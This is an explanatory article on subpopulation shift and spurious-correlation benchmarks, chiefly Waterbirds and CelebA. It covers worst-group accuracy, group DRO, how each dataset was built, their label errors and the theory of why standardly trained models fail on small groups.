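# Subpopulation Shift and Spurious-Correlation Benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA and Their Successors

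## What is subpopulation shift, and what does worst-group accuracy measure?

Subpopulation shift occurs when the data a machine-learning model is tested or used on contain the same kinds of example as its training data, but in different proportions. For example, a hospital might train a model mostly on scans of men and then use it on equal numbers of men and women. A model that fails on a rare kind of example can still have a high overall score as long as that kind stays rare, so researchers have built benchmarks (shared datasets with an agreed way of scoring) to catch such failures. The two best known are Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs, and CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair in celebrity portraits.

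### Basic terms

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training uses a set of examples with their correct labels, the training set, to set the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters. Researchers use a second set of labelled examples, the validation set, for model selection, which means choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. They keep a third set, the test set, for the final score.

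Most models in this field are first trained on a large general dataset, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on the task at hand. The backbone is the network, usually pretrained, that turns an image or text into a list of numbers called features. A final layer then uses the features to choose a class. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where they fine-tuned a pretrained image network called ResNet-50. It remains a common backbone for these benchmarks.

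Standard training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from the correct label. Every example counts equally, so a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in the average.

A group is a subset of the data that the benchmark's designers define in advance, usually by combining one class with one value of some attribute. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. The bird itself is the core feature, and the background is a spurious attribute, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it.

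### From a mixture of groups to the worst group

Let P_g stand for the distribution of examples within group g. The training distribution is then a mixture,

P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g,

where α_g is the share of group g and the shares add up to 1. The test distribution has the same ingredients in other amounts:

P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g.

Under the strict definition of subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also has some training examples. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, distinguishes this from domain generalisation, where the test data come from hospitals, cameras or other sources that are not in the training set.

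Let L_g be a trained model's average loss on group g. The model's loss on the test distribution is Σ_g β_g L_g, and the difference from its training-distribution loss is Σ_g (β_g − α_g) L_g. If the model has the same loss on every group, this difference is zero however the shares change. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the loss can change by at most the total share that moves between groups times the gap between the highest and lowest group loss. A shift towards easier groups lowers the loss.

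The trouble is that nobody knows the β_g in advance. A cautious designer can ask how bad the loss could get under any choice of shares, and the answer takes three steps. Call the group with the highest loss w. Since no L_g exceeds L_w,

Σ_g β_g L_g ≤ Σ_g β_g L_w = L_w,

because the shares add up to 1. So no mixture can do worse than L_w. And one mixture does exactly that badly, namely the one that consists entirely of group w. Therefore

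max over β of Σ_g β_g L_g = max over g of L_g.

Although there are infinitely many possible test distributions, one can find the worst case by checking a handful of groups one at a time. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the training method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, aims to minimise the model's average loss on its worst group.

The same argument works for accuracy with the signs reversed. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on the separate groups. A model that scores 60% on its worst group will score at least 60% on any mixture of those groups, leaving sampling error aside. (The group with the lowest accuracy may not be the one with the highest loss, since loss also depends on how confident the model is in its mistakes.) Groups can be defined without using the label. In a satellite-image task from Koh and colleagues, a model identified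 land use correctly in 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, its worst region.

Worst-group accuracy is a pessimistic standard, since no birdwatcher will submit only photos of waterbirds on land. But Sagawa and colleagues chose it because it was less pessimistic than earlier work in robust optimisation, which often guarded against every distribution within some distance of the training data, including many implausible ones. Using groups limits the shifts considered to those that someone has reason to expect.

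### A classifier that uses only the background

The arithmetic is easy with Waterbirds because its designers pasted birds onto backgrounds and could set the proportions. The example below uses the group sizes in *ExMap* (2024) and a classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water, regardless of the bird.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
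|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

This classifier is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, and the classifier is right on 2,897 of its 5,794 images, exactly half. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%. It also reaches the bound on the change in loss, because about 45% of the data has moved from groups it always classifies correctly to groups it always misclassifies, raising the error rate by 45 percentage points.

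Sagawa and colleagues calculate average test accuracy on Waterbirds by weighting each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the *training* set. The background-only classifier would therefore average 95%, rather than the 50% it would get without this weighting. Their ordinary ERM model, trained until it fitted the training data perfectly, had an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It was clearly using the bird to some extent, but this would be hard to tell from the average alone, which is only 2.3 points above the background-only classifier's.

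Some studies also report adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which would be 50% for the background-only classifier. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses it for a theoretical analysis because it changes smoothly as the model changes, unlike worst-group accuracy, which is a minimum. In its experiments, the two measures tended to rise together.

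### The assumption that groups stay the same inside

All of this requires P_g, the joint distribution of inputs and labels within group g, to be the same in training and at test. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states this condition formally, allowing only the group shares to differ. Worst-group accuracy provides a floor only under this condition.

A model's worst-group accuracy can fall sharply when the makeup of a group changes between training and testing. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) altered CelebA so that no blond men in the training set wore glasses and all blond men in the test set did, while the group labels stayed the same. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, but its average accuracy hardly changed (92.6% to 92.4%). The worst-group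 accuracy of their own method, which also guards against variation within each group, fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%. Blond men with glasses are a small part of an already small group, so these figures are presumably rough, but a drop of nearly 30 points is hard to attribute to chance.

How much accuracy falls depends on what changes. Jo and colleagues also restricted the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and to seabirds at test. Group DRO then scored 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on an unshifted version of Waterbirds with some mislabelled species corrected. We should expect such drops in a small group, since 56 photographs cannot cover much of the variety among waterbirds on land.

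### Four types of shift

Group shares can change in several ways, and they do not all cause the same failure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, divide subpopulation shift into four basic types. They treat an input x as a combination of core features x_core and attributes a, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of label y as a product:

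P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The core term measures how strongly the core features indicate the label, and Yang and colleagues assume it stays fixed. The attribute term is above 1 when an attribute is more common with this label than otherwise expected, which shifts the prediction towards the label. The class term, P(y), is how common the label is.

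A spurious correlation distorts the attribute term. In *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment*, an MIT article about the study, Nadis gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model trained on these images uses grass as evidence for "cow" and is likely to classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are much rarer than others. Nadis's example is a set of chest X-rays with 100 male pneumonia patients for every female one. A model trained on this set will probably learn to detect pneumonia better in men. The example shows attribute imbalance alone only if men outnumber women just as heavily among the healthy patients. If half the healthy patients were women, being male would itself be evidence of pneumonia, and the dataset would also contain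 a spurious correlation.

Under class imbalance, some labels are more common than others, as when healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 1,000 to 1. The class term then pushes the prediction towards "healthy" for every patient.

The remaining type is the unseen attribute, which Yang and colleagues call attribute generalisation. Here the training set has male pneumonia patients but no female ones, yet the model will have to diagnose women. In the notation above, α_g is zero and β_g is not, so this falls outside subpopulation shift in the strict sense. Reweighting cannot help a group that has no training examples.

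Yang and colleagues measure how much of each type a dataset contains. Their tool is entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty: the entropy of a two-way label is 1 bit when the classes are equally common and approaches 0 as one class takes over. For class imbalance they use normalised entropy, H(Y) / log(number of classes), which equals 1 when all classes are equally common. The same formula applied to the attribute A measures attribute imbalance. For spurious correlation they use normalised mutual information,

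2 I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)),

where I(A; Y) is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The result is 0 if attribute and label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. On the Waterbirds training set, uncertainty about the type of bird is 0.78 bits, and knowing the background removes 0.54 of them; the normalised figure is 0.67. For unseen attributes there is only a yes or no: either the test set has a group that the training set lacks, or it does not.

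| Dataset | Label; attribute | Normalised mutual information | Normalised entropy of attribute | Normalised entropy of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | Blond or not; gender | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation of two sentences; negation words | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
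| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia on X-ray; hospital | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Waterbirds is the outlier in this table. CelebA is a standard test of spurious correlation, but by these measures its class imbalance is clearer than its spurious correlation. MultiNLI was also first used in this field as a spurious-correlation benchmark, but Yang and colleagues classify it as a case of attribute imbalance because few of its sentences contain a negation word.

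The mutual-information score can be low even when a spurious correlation is strong. In CXRMultisite, 90% of pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of healthy patients from another, yet the score is only 0.13. Pneumonia is so rare in this dataset that there is little uncertainty about the label to remove, and with these entropies the score could not have exceeded roughly 0.38. The score also does not reflect how easily a network can detect the attribute in the input, a limitation that Yang and colleagues point out.

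### The relation to minimax fairness

When the groups are demographic, minimizing the worst group's loss is the same objective as minimax fairness, which *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) applied to classification. The paper also required that no other available classifier be at least as good for every group and better for at least one, so that no group has a higher loss than necessary unless another group benefits.

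The main alternative to minimax fairness is to require equal error rates across groups. Suppose the best attainable error rates are 10% for one group and 20% for another. Equalizing them then requires raising the first group's rate to 20%, which does not help the second group. The central argument of *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) is that no group has a higher error rate under a minimax solution than under an equal-error one. But minimax fairness allows gaps between groups, so a better worst-group score does not show that a model treats groups alike.

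A more difficult objection is that some groups may be harder to predict than others. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, point out that worst-group loss compares raw losses as if they meant the same for every group. They propose comparing how much of its achievable improvement over a simple baseline each group gets. The objection has little force for Waterbirds, since the background doesn't change what kind of bird is shown. It matters more for medical records or online comments, where one group's labels may be noisier, and a low score for that group may then reveal little about the model.

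Fairness research also tends to define groups by attribute alone, whereas most of these benchmarks define them by attribute and label together. Every example in such a group has the same correct answer, so accuracy on "waterbirds on land" is the share of those waterbirds that the model recognises, which is called recall. Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, the share of the model's "waterbird" answers that are correct. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on both a group of 10 sick patients and a group of 10,000 healthy ones, its worst-group accuracy is 90%, but it flags 9 sick people and 1,000 healthy ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are correct. Yang and colleagues found that trained models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the worst class.

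## How were Waterbirds and CelebA built, and how realistic are they?

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves and chose how often each kind of bird would appear on each background. The images are artificial, but their designers knew which background was in each one. For CelebA, they picked two labels from an existing collection of celebrity portraits and had to accept whatever correlation it contained. These photographs are real, but the labels depend on annotators' judgements of hair colour and gender.

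### Building Waterbirds

The birds in Waterbirds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species label and a mask that marks the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene.

Sagawa and colleagues grouped the 200 CUB species into two classes. A bird is a waterbird if it is on their list of seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) or waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Forty-three species are on this list, and the other 157 should be landbirds. The rule is more convenient than ornithologically accurate. For example, the Belted Kingfisher counts as a landbird, although it lives on fish.

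They then cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

CUB has an official division into 5,994 training photographs and 5,794 test photographs. Sagawa and colleagues kept it, but set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. *ExMap* lists the group sizes in each split:

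| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All images | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The validation and test sets divide each class evenly between the two backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The test set has 1,284 waterbirds, 642 of them on land. With the training proportions, only about 64 would be on land, and a single image would move that group's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. In the validation set, the training proportions would leave about 13 waterbirds on land, far too few for choosing a model's settings.

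Balancing makes it easier to compare training methods, which was the aim, but it is unrealistic. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set is usually a random sample of the available training data and just as skewed, so tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, so anyone who tunes a method on it has more evidence about the rare groups than the training data contain.

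Since a program assembles the images, other researchers can generate their own copies. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) used such a copy and warned that it might differ slightly from the original because of its random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. *Just Train Twice* (2021) kept the original splits. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a different draw of species could plausibly affect a model's score.

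### CelebA and the text datasets

CelebA dates from 2015, and its makers intended it for research on recognising facial attributes. It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 true-or-false attributes for each image, as Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, describe. Sagawa and colleagues made "blond hair" the label and "male" the spurious attribute. They used the official splits, which are meant to keep all pictures of one person in the same set, and left the proportions alone. Jo and colleagues give the group sizes:

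| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All images | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In CelebA's training set, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, but the non-blond images are almost evenly divided between women and men, so gender alone predicts the label poorly. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right on 55% of the training images, while one that always answered "not blond" would be right on 85%. For Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background is right on 95%.

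When hair colour is ambiguous, gender helps a classifier predict the label. The training set has about one blond woman for every three non-blond women, but one blond man for every 48 non-blond men. By Bayes' theorem, to maximise average accuracy, a classifier should call a woman blond when the evidence from her hair favours "blond" by more than about 3 to 1, but should require more than 48 to 1 for a man. If someone's sandy hair favours "blond" by 10 to 1, the classifier should answer "blond" for a woman and "not blond" for a man. This probably partly explains why Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of only 41.1% with standard training.

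The CelebA test set is as skewed as the training set, because researchers can't generate more photographs of real blond male celebrities to balance it. It has 180 blond men, so misclassifying one lowers that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

Two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, are often used alongside the image benchmarks. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that are more common in contradictions. The smallest group, in which the second sentence is implied and contains one of these words, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic online comments, and the attributes record whether a comment mentions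 a demographic group, such as a religion. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that standard training gives a worst-group accuracy of 65.9% on MultiNLI and 55.6% on CivilComments, compared with average accuracies of 82.8% and 92.1%.

### Errors in Waterbirds

Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found two faults in Waterbirds while testing their training method. Some of the Places backgrounds already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could show a landbird in front and a waterbird behind it, and a model that answered "waterbird" would not be clearly wrong. They removed these images by hand. They also corrected the labels of landbirds marked "waterbird", errors they attributed to similar species names.

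Jo and colleagues identify the mislabelled species as the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three are land birds, but "Western" and "Eastern" both contain "tern", so the errors very probably came from a program that searched the species names for words on the waterbird list. Such a program would make exactly these mistakes, because the only other CUB species with "Western" or "Eastern" in their names, the Western Grebe and the Western Gull, are waterbirds.

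Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat the mistake in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, which builds a new test from the CUB photographs and lists all three species as waterbirds.

CUB also has errors in its species labels, but these should matter less. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used a corrected set of labels and dropped 119 images because their true species were not among CUB's 200. Most such errors presumably involve similar species, such as two kinds of sparrow, and so don't change whether a bird is labelled a waterbird or a landbird.

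### How much did the correction matter?

Taghanaki and colleagues' standard model reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected data, which they compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. Taken at face value, the comparison means that faulty data caused about half of the errors on the worst group.

But the two figures come from different teams with different training recipes, and the recipe alone can change the score a lot. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0%, 21.3% and 6.7% from standard training on the same images, depending on how long they trained the model and how strongly they penalised large parameters. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reports 63.7%, or 80.7% with data augmentation (randomly altering the training images, typically by cropping or flipping them). The 80.7% was reached without correcting the data, and it almost equals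 the score of Taghanaki and colleagues.

| Source | Version of Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, default settings | Original | 60.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | Original | 62.6% |
| *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* | Original | 63.7% |
| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting* | Original | 74.9% |
| *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, with augmentation | Original | 80.7% |
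| Taghanaki and colleagues | Corrected | 80.8% |

The group sizes allow a rough estimate of how much the label errors can lower a test score. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so three mislabelled species account for about 87. About 43 of those should have a land background, which puts them among the 642 "waterbirds on land". If a model correctly classifies all 43 as landbirds, the benchmark counts 43 errors. If such a model scores 60%, it gets 385 of the 642 images right. Without those 43 images, it gets 385 of 599 right, or 64%. By the same calculation, a score of 74.9% rises to 80%. The mislabelled test images can therefore lower scores in this range by about four or five points.

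Cleaner training labels and the removal of images with a second bird might each add something. Jo and colleagues report that Group DRO scored 90.6% on the original labels and 94.1% on corrected ones, while their own method scored 90.8% and 95.1%. These gains of about four points are in line with the estimate, although neither method is standard training. The correction probably accounts for around five of the 20 points, and differences in training for most of the rest.

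The choice of baseline also affects how much a remedy seems to help. On the corrected data, Taghanaki and colleagues measured 89.3% for group DRO, 8.5 points above their standard model. Sagawa and colleagues got 86.0% from group DRO with early stopping, 26 points above the 60.0% that people usually quote for standard training.

### The labels in CelebA

Wu and colleagues had two people label the same 1,000 CelebA images independently. The two disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about "male" on 23. For comparison, they disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images and about "oval face" on 466, which is only slightly better than chance.

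CelebA's labels are also inconsistent. The collection contains many copies of the same picture with different edits, and Wu and colleagues examined 5,068 pairs of copies. In 112 pairs, only one copy has the blond label. Most of the people in these pictures aren't blond, and the counts imply that only 859 pairs have the blond label on at least one copy. The label differs in 13% of those pairs. The "male" label differs in just 12 of the 5,068 pairs.

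*Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) found that some CelebA labels vary between pictures of the same person. Not all of this variation is error, since people dye their hair. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimated from a human check that 85% of annotations across CelebA's 40 attributes were correct.

Doubtful labels distort results most in the smallest group, blond men. Many of the blond men that a model gets wrong may have sandy or light brown hair, which people disagree about. Some methods, including that of Jo and colleagues, now score around 90% on CelebA's worst group, and two careful annotators agree about blond hair on only 90% of images. The agreement rate for blond men could be higher or lower, but it is still hard to say what a further gain of one or two points would mean.

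Errors in the gender label could matter even more, because women mislabelled as male could make up a large share of the small "blond men" group. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled "male" and judged 21 of them, or 4.2%, to be wrong. The error rate for "not male" was only 0.18%. At the 4.2% rate, about 2,900 of the 68,261 training images labelled "male" would show women. If 24% of those women were blond, like women in the training set generally, they would account for nearly 700 of the 1,387 "blond men".

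That figure is probably too high. It is based on 21 images, and if the gender label were wrong this often at random, far more than 12 pairs of copies would disagree. But even a quarter as many errors would put more than 150 women in the group. A standard model would classify them easily, which would inflate the score for blond men.

### The objection to CelebA's gender attribute

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, object to CelebA on ethical grounds. The benchmark relates hair colour to a binary "gender" that an outside annotator assigned from a photograph. They argue that this reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark. Nevertheless, in their own experiments, it was one of the more valid benchmarks by their criteria.

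One could defend CelebA by arguing that a network has access only to a person's appearance, so an annotator's impression is the right attribute to record, particularly when the aim is to stop models from relying on it. This reasonably answers the complaint that the label doesn't measure gender, but it doesn't address the harm that Bell and colleagues describe. The dataset still sorts every face into "male" or "not male", and researchers treat that sorting as normal in each new study that uses it. The research doesn't depend on this example either, because other pairs of label and attribute can test the same methods.

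### The case for and against pasted images

Pasting birds onto backgrounds avoids much of this trouble with labels. A program chose every background in Waterbirds, so nobody had to judge an image's group by looking at it. The "tern" mistake shows that such a dataset can still have wrong labels, but an error of that kind follows a rule, and anyone who knows the rule can fix it quickly.

The designers can also set the strength of the correlation. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) compared six strengths. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of standard training was 84.4% with the weakest correlation and 30.3% with the strongest. On CelebA the range was narrower, from 62.2% to 40.0%. The 54-point fall on Waterbirds is good evidence that the correlation with the background causes the failure, rather than, for example, waterbirds being hard to recognise. The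 usual Waterbirds scores therefore depend heavily on the 95% correlation that its designers happened to choose. We cannot infer from them how badly a classifier would do on real bird photographs, where the correlation might be much weaker.

Bell and colleagues altered the birds and the backgrounds separately. They measured how much harder the spurious correlation made the task by the performance gap between a standard model and one trained with extra weight on small groups. The difficulty fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the shortcut less useful, and rose when they added noise to the birds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of the dataset with urban and rural backgrounds. Each of these changes would be hard to make with photographs that had no masks.

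Masks are useful even without pasting. Wang and colleagues tested whether correcting a vision-language model's answers about particular images carried over to other photographs of the same species. With one correction method, the model was right on 83.8% of the new photographs. This rose to 92.4% when they masked out everything except the bird, so the backgrounds must have been causing some of the errors.

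The main argument against pasted images is that they look nothing like what a camera would record. In a photograph of a swimming duck, the water hides its legs. Cut out and pasted into a bamboo forest, the duck hangs in the air with its lower half missing. Real photographs also have consistent light and scale, and the bird's posture suits the place. The signs of pasting cannot give away the label, since they are in every image, but a sharp outline may make the bird easier to separate from its surroundings than it would be in nature. Benchmarks made from natural photographs avoid this problem, though they usually give up the exact control. (Pasted or not, the birds are not new to most backbones, since the usual pretraining dataset, ImageNet, has classes for albatrosses and pelicans, among others.)

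Waterbirds is also simple because it tests only one shortcut, the background. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points this out and calls the assumption of a single shortcut tenuous. A real photograph might have several, such as the background, the photographer's watermark and the time of day. A method could remove a model's reliance on one of these but not the others, and Waterbirds would not reveal it.

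Another problem is that some remedies resemble the way the dataset was made. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to separate the bird from its background, so that the two can vary independently. Its main experiments use 287 images that an annotator marked by hand in a little over four hours, instead of the masks that come with the dataset. This is a fair test of whether the method needs only a manageable amount of labeling. But Sagawa and colleagues produced the images in a similar way, so we should expect background swapping to work better on birds that someone has already cut out once than on birds half hidden by reeds.

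## Why do standardly trained models fail on small groups?

Sagawa and colleagues found that a standard model can fit small groups perfectly in training and still fail on them at test. So the failures can't be explained just by training neglecting small groups because they have little weight in the average loss. Their default Waterbirds model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet it was right on only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 99.9% in training and 41.1% at test.

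They then tried to stop the models from fitting the training data so closely. One method was a much stronger penalty on large parameters (10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA). The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. Neither rescued standard training:

| Dataset | Settings | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
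|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI | Default | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |

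A network trained with default settings has enough parameters to memorise exceptions. It can fit a particular waterbird in a bamboo forest by an accidental detail of that photograph, which doesn't help it classify other waterbirds in bamboo forests. With a strong penalty, the network can't memorise as much, so some training errors remain, and they raise the average loss least if they fall on a small group. On Waterbirds, a worst-group training accuracy of 35.7% means 36 misclassified waterbirds on land, which lowers average training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points. Neglect of the small group therefore explains why the penalised models fail, but not why the default ones do.

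### Why memorising the exceptions can be cheapest

A network that fits every training image could in principle rely on the bird and memorise only the photographs in which the bird is hard to identify. To explain why it uses the background instead, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analysed a simple linear model. Every example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, each either +1 or −1. The two agree in the majority groups and disagree in the minority groups. The classifier receives:

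- a core feature, equal to y plus random noise;
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus much weaker noise;
- N further numbers that are pure noise.

The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. When N is far larger than the number of training examples, n, each example's noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in every other example. Training can then correct the prediction on one example by adding weight in the direction of its noise, with almost no effect on other predictions. This memorisation doesn't help on test examples, because their noise is different.

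Many sets of weights now fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the set with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. Memorising an example adds to this sum, so the solution that wins is one that memorises little. Sagawa and colleagues compared the sums for two kinds of classifier:

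spurious feature only: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ n_min / σ² (for the best such classifier)

core feature only: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ n / σ²

Here n_min is the number of minority examples, σ² is the size of the noise features, and the c's are constants. A classifier that uses the spurious feature must memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature must memorise a fixed fraction of all examples, because the core feature is noisy in every group. When the minority is small enough, using the spurious feature therefore requires less memorisation.

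If the minority is at most 1 in 2,001 examples and the spurious feature is precise enough, the worst-group error is provably at least two-thirds once there are enough noise features. Without noise features, a classifier trained with equal weight on each group can keep that error below a quarter.

Waterbirds is much less extreme, since its backgrounds mislead on 5% of the training images. By the same reasoning, though, using the background requires less memorisation if a classifier based on the birds would have to memorise more than roughly 5% of the images. The argument fits CelebA less well. A classifier that used only gender would have to memorise 45% of the training images, so a trained network more plausibly combines gender with hair.

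The 2020 paper also tested the effect of model size. On CelebA, worst-group test error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to above 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data, even as average error fell. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models that fit all the training data.

Model size explains why giving small groups extra weight stops working, but not why standard training fails on them. All of these models were trained with the extra weight, and Sagawa and colleagues found that without it worst-group error was high at every size. Once a linear model can fit every example, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same solution. Discarding majority examples does change the solution, because it leaves fewer examples for a core-feature classifier to memorise. A large CelebA network trained on a balanced 3.4%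 of the images had a worst-group error of only 15.1%, as expected from this explanation.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, revised the model by enlarging the spurious feature so that gradient descent learns it faster. In their simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. Without noise features, the classifier used the spurious feature first, but its remaining errors on the minority examples then pushed it towards the core feature until it was accurate on every group. When noise features were added, the classifier memorised the minority examples instead, so the loss fell to zero and training stopped pushing it towards the core feature.

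Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations do not always cause poor generalisation on their own, but do when combined with memorisation. Their result concerns classifiers trained with almost no penalty until they fit all the training data, so it doesn't cover the strongly penalised models above, which memorised less and did worse.

There is some evidence of the same division inside real networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but hardly affect accuracy on majority examples.

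### Why easy features come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones. It concerns the course of training, whereas the memorisation argument concerns its end. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on artificial data with one feature on which a straight boundary could separate the classes and several that needed more complicated boundaries. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. Backgrounds are presumably simple in this sense, since a lake and a forest differ in colour and texture across most of the image.

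The effect begins with the first steps of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) calculates how fast an example's margin, its distance on the correct side of the decision boundary, initially changes:

majority: ½ [β_c + β_s (2α − 1)]

minority: ½ [β_c − β_s (2α − 1)]

β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features, and α is the share of examples in which the attribute agrees with the label. For majority examples the two features pull the same way. For minority examples they pull in opposite directions, and the margin can start by getting worse. With α at 95%, as in Waterbirds, this happens as soon as the spurious feature is about 11% stronger than the core feature.

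LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the whole process in a two-layer network. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is any use alone. A third input simply equals the label, except in a share λ of examples. In the later phase of training, the weight w on this shortcut changes at each step by approximately

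η w (1 − λ − ψ),

where η is the step size and ψ is roughly the probability that the network assigns to the correct label on majority examples. ψ starts near one half, so the weight grows quickly at first and then more slowly as ψ approaches 1 − λ. Meanwhile, the growing shortcut suppresses learning of the core feature, partly because examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute little to further training.

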